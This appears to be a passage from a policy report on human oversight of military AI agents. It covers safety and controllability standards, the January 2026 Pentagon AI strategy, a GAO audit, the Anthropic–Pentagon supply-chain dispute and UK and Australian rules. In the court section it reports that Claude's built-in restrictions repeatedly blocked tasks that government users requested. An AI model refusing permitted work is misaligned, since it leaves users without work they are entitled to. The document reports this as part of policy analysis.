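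The same standard is less demanding in how it classifies software. The severity of a possible accident and the amount of control the software has together determine how closely engineers must examine it. Suppose the headquarters agent's plan could send a fuel convoy onto a broken bridge and kill people. If the software controlled the trucks and nobody could intervene, engineers would have to analyse its requirements, architecture, design and code, and run in-depth safety tests. If they class it as only giving information to a decision-maker, they can skip analysing the design and code.

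The software therefore gets a lighter examination when a human is present, even if nobody has measured how often that human catches an error. A programme could close this gap itself by claiming the lighter category only after a team trial. It is also debatable whether a strike on the wrong building counts as a "mishap" under the standard, which concerns unintentional harm, because the soldiers intended the strike but not the deaths of those inside.

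International standards are similarly uneven. ISO/IEC 42001 covers how an organisation manages AI, and companies can be certified against it. Certification shows that a supplier has a management process, but it shows little about the design of a particular screen. ISO 9241-210 describes how to design interactive systems around their users and evaluate them with those users. ISO/IEC TS 8200 covers controllability, including how control passes between a machine and a person, and is the most relevant of the three to stopping an agent partway through its work.

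| Standard or guidance | Main subject | What it offers for human review |
|---|---|---|
| NIST's agent identity work | Security | Evidence of which person or agent made a request |
| NIST's control overlays | Security | Controls on access and logs; the catalogue behind them includes approval by two people |
| NIST's AI Risk Management Framework | Risk management | A process for defining and assessing oversight |
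| MIL-STD-46855 | Human engineering | Analysis of tasks and workload, and tests with users |
| MIL-STD-1472 | Human engineering | Criteria for displays, controls and alarms |
| MIL-STD-882E | Safety | A ranking of safeguards, with procedures near the bottom |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Management | Organisational responsibility, with nothing specific to one screen |
| ISO 9241-210 | Human-centred design | Design and evaluation with real users |
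| ISO/IEC TS 8200 | Controllability | Transfer of control between machine and person |

None of these documents binds a supplier unless the contract cites it. The contract should also name the edition and the parts that apply, because a reference to "applicable human factors standards" is almost as vague as "a human shall remain in the loop".

### What the January 2026 strategy changed

On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued the AI strategy that launched Agent Network. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, an audit published on 14 October 2026, describes the strategy's emphasis on a "wartime footing", with new timelines for AI development and metrics for AI's effect on the mission. The strategy also set a goal of deploying vendors' latest models within 30 days of public release. It treats delays in testing, certification and contracting as operational risks.

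A programme manager ordinarily has to show that an agent is ready before fielding it, but under the strategy, a manager who wants six more weeks for a team trial must explain why the delay is worth the danger to forces waiting for the agent.

The department has a serious argument for this. The strategy states that the risks of moving too slowly are greater than the risks of imperfect alignment, meaning AI that does not quite do what people intend. Adversaries are investing heavily in military AI, as GAO also acknowledges, and soldiers can die because a tool they need is still awaiting approval. Some approval processes protect nobody and continue only out of habit.

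The main objection is that the two risks are not equally visible. A missed deadline shows up on a chart the same week, while an error that a tired planner approved may stay hidden until a convoy reaches the bridge. An officer whose superiors measure speed will naturally focus on the deadline. If testing is treated as the obstacle, it also becomes harder to answer the Brennan Center's complaint that many claims for military AI remain untested. The department's older policy already aimed partly at speed. GAO notes that the Pentagon adopted its Responsible AI approach partly to speed up adoption by overcoming hesitancy.

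A 30-day target can leave enough time for a team trial. In the 1,200-file trial described earlier, each caseworker spends only 12 hours reviewing. Much of the delay would come from deciding the correct answers and writing realistic errors. A programme that keeps a sealed bank of test files could test each new model within the 30 days. It would need funding for staff to replace files as reviewers came to recognise them.

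### GAO's audit of October 2026

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which should help programmes with such work, is short of staff. Its Responsible AI Division had three of its ten authorised positions filled in February 2026, according to Oliverio's *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), which summarises the rest of GAO's findings, reports that one of the ten positions was for an AI ethicist. The office told GAO that it was unlikely to fill the vacancies while it reorganised.

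In 2022 the department divided its plan for responsible AI into 64 lines of effort, such as developing tools and training. According to its own documents, 29 of them (about 45%) were incomplete in April 2026. The count doesn't separate nearly finished work from work that nobody has started, but newer policies rely on the plan, and four years is a long time to leave it unfinished.

The working council that coordinates this effort did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials blamed other priorities, including work on a toolkit for generative AI. Four components told GAO that during the gap they had run into problems that collaboration would have helped to solve. The council has resumed its meetings, but it has no charter setting out its responsibilities or how often it must meet, and GAO warned that it could stop meeting again.

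GAO recommended giving the council defined roles and a meeting schedule, and addressing the division's staffing needs. It also suggested that Congress consider ordering the department to carry out earlier recommendations on AI. The department agreed with both new recommendations in an email, but the earlier ones were still open in May 2026.

Confusion over roles dates back to at least November 2024, when the DoD Inspector General reported that two documents meant to define the office's responsibilities were still drafts, which left others in the department unsure what it was responsible for. The office used to report directly to the deputy secretary, but since August 2025 it has reported to the under secretary for research and engineering. It must both speed up the adoption of AI and oversee its responsible use, and the January strategy gives much more weight to speed.

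Some survey answers show where a requirement can fail even in a willing programme. A Marine Corps respondent said that the department's responsible AI tools were not available on classified systems, where a headquarters agent would normally run. An Air Force respondent said that suppliers' proprietary models lacked transparency about data and algorithms, a problem that a contract has to address before it is signed. However, nine of the ten components had set up oversight bodies in their guidance or taken steps to do so. According to *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026), officials described weapons and other projects that do not always closely follow the guidelines. GAO examined how the department organises and staffs this work but did not measure whether reviewers catch errors.

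### Limits set by suppliers

A supplier can also try to limit how its product is used by refusing to sell it for certain purposes. The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon is the main test of this approach so far.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how the dispute began. Intelligence and defence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. In autumn 2025 the department wanted to add Claude to GenAI.mil and asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The January strategy then required "any lawful use" language in all the department's contracts for AI services.

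Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that surveillance law had not caught up with what AI could do. He accepted that the department makes military decisions and offered to help it move to another supplier. Hegseth called the concerns "understandable" but would not let a vendor hold a veto. At a meeting on 24 February, he gave the company three days to agree. If it did not, the department would label it a supply chain risk, or might invoke a law compelling it to provide the model without restrictions.

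Anthropic refused on 26 February, and the next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) records that Hegseth signed a formal determination on 3 March, and that on 6 March the department ordered its staff to remove Claude within 180 days.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had relied on two statutes, and the courts reached opposite results. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism, denied it due process and lacked grounds for the label under one of the statutes. She also wrote that the department is free to choose its AI vendor.

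On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the exclusion of Claude under the other statute by two votes to one. *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) held that the department had ample support for seeing a security risk. Restrictions that Anthropic builds into its models had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked, and the two sides had disagreed about whether the contract allowed Claude's use in a military operation abroad. The majority found no retaliation, because the department had acted because Anthropic had refused a contract term, not because of its views about regulation.

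The two courts reached different conclusions from similar facts. According to the California record, the refusals at one health agency came from the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. The restrictions on military use existed only in contract terms, and the company had no technical means of enforcing them and could not directly see how the department used its model. That makes sabotage less likely, but it also means the restrictions would have provided little oversight even if the Pentagon had accepted them, because only the Pentagon could have checked compliance.

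On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued in its petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). CCIA, a technology trade association, objects in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling leaves contractors uncertain about what could count as a risk. Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, listed the case as ongoing in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has since 2018 reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive.

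In early December the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude still stood, but the California judgment had struck down the wider measures. The department had said in September that it had stopped using Anthropic's products, including in Maven. The practical position resembles the one MeriTalk described after the provisional rulings in the spring, when contractors could not use Claude in their Pentagon work but could use it elsewhere, and other agencies could remain customers.

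Other laboratories accepted the department's terms. Huamani (2026), in *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*, notes that OpenAI made its own deal within hours of Anthropic's punishment. The contract language OpenAI published allows all lawful purposes but bars using its models to direct autonomous weapons independently wherever law, regulation or department policy requires human control. That restriction depends on existing rules, and Directive 3000.09 does not require a person to approve each strike, although the wording sounds close to what Anthropic wanted. The contract language cites the directive's January 2023 text, which might offer some protection if a revision is weaker.

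Suppliers know more than anyone about how their models fail, which is a good reason to listen to them, but there is also a good argument against letting a company decide what a democratic government's armed forces may do. The cases so far suggest that a supplier's refusal has little effect on policy when a competitor will sign. Refusal also addresses only a small part of the problem. Amodei said in June that Anthropic did not know whether Claude played any part in the Minab strike, but that such a use would not have crossed its red lines. The company's two restrictions would also have allowed the headquarters agent and its outdated bridge report.

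A programme can require the supplier to disclose the conditions under which it tested the model, the tasks the model failed and any restrictions built into it. This provides most of the benefit without giving anyone a veto. An "any lawful use" clause limits what the supplier can forbid, but the department can still write an approval gate into its own requirements.

### Australia and the United Kingdom

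Australia's Digital Transformation Agency writes expectations that are easier to turn into contract terms. Its AI technical standard, published in July 2025, covers a system from design to retirement and divides each stage into numbered statements, with separate criteria that officials can check. This format suits agents because a criterion can specify which actions need approval, who may give it and what record proves that they did. A buyer can copy a numbered criterion into a specification and attach a test to it, unlike a vague term such as "suitable". However, Australia's general policy on AI in government does not apply to its defence portfolio, so these criteria fit the benefits agent better than the headquarters agent.

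The UK Ministry of Defence addresses the military side more directly in JSP 936, its November 2024 rules for dependable AI. The rules cover AI throughout defence, from office software to weapons, so they apply to decision support, which Directive 3000.09 probably leaves out. Each major part of the ministry must have a senior officer responsible for AI, and uses with greater ethical risk need approval from more senior people. The rules also cover how people and AI work as a team.

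JSP 936 is an internal rulebook, so it reaches suppliers through their contracts, just as American policy does. British contracts can also cite separate defence standards, one on human factors and another on safety that calls for a structured safety case. A British headquarters agent would have a named senior officer responsible for it and a place in the approval process. Its supplier could still deliver a screen that hides the age of the bridge report, unless the contract required the screen to show it and somebody tested that it did.
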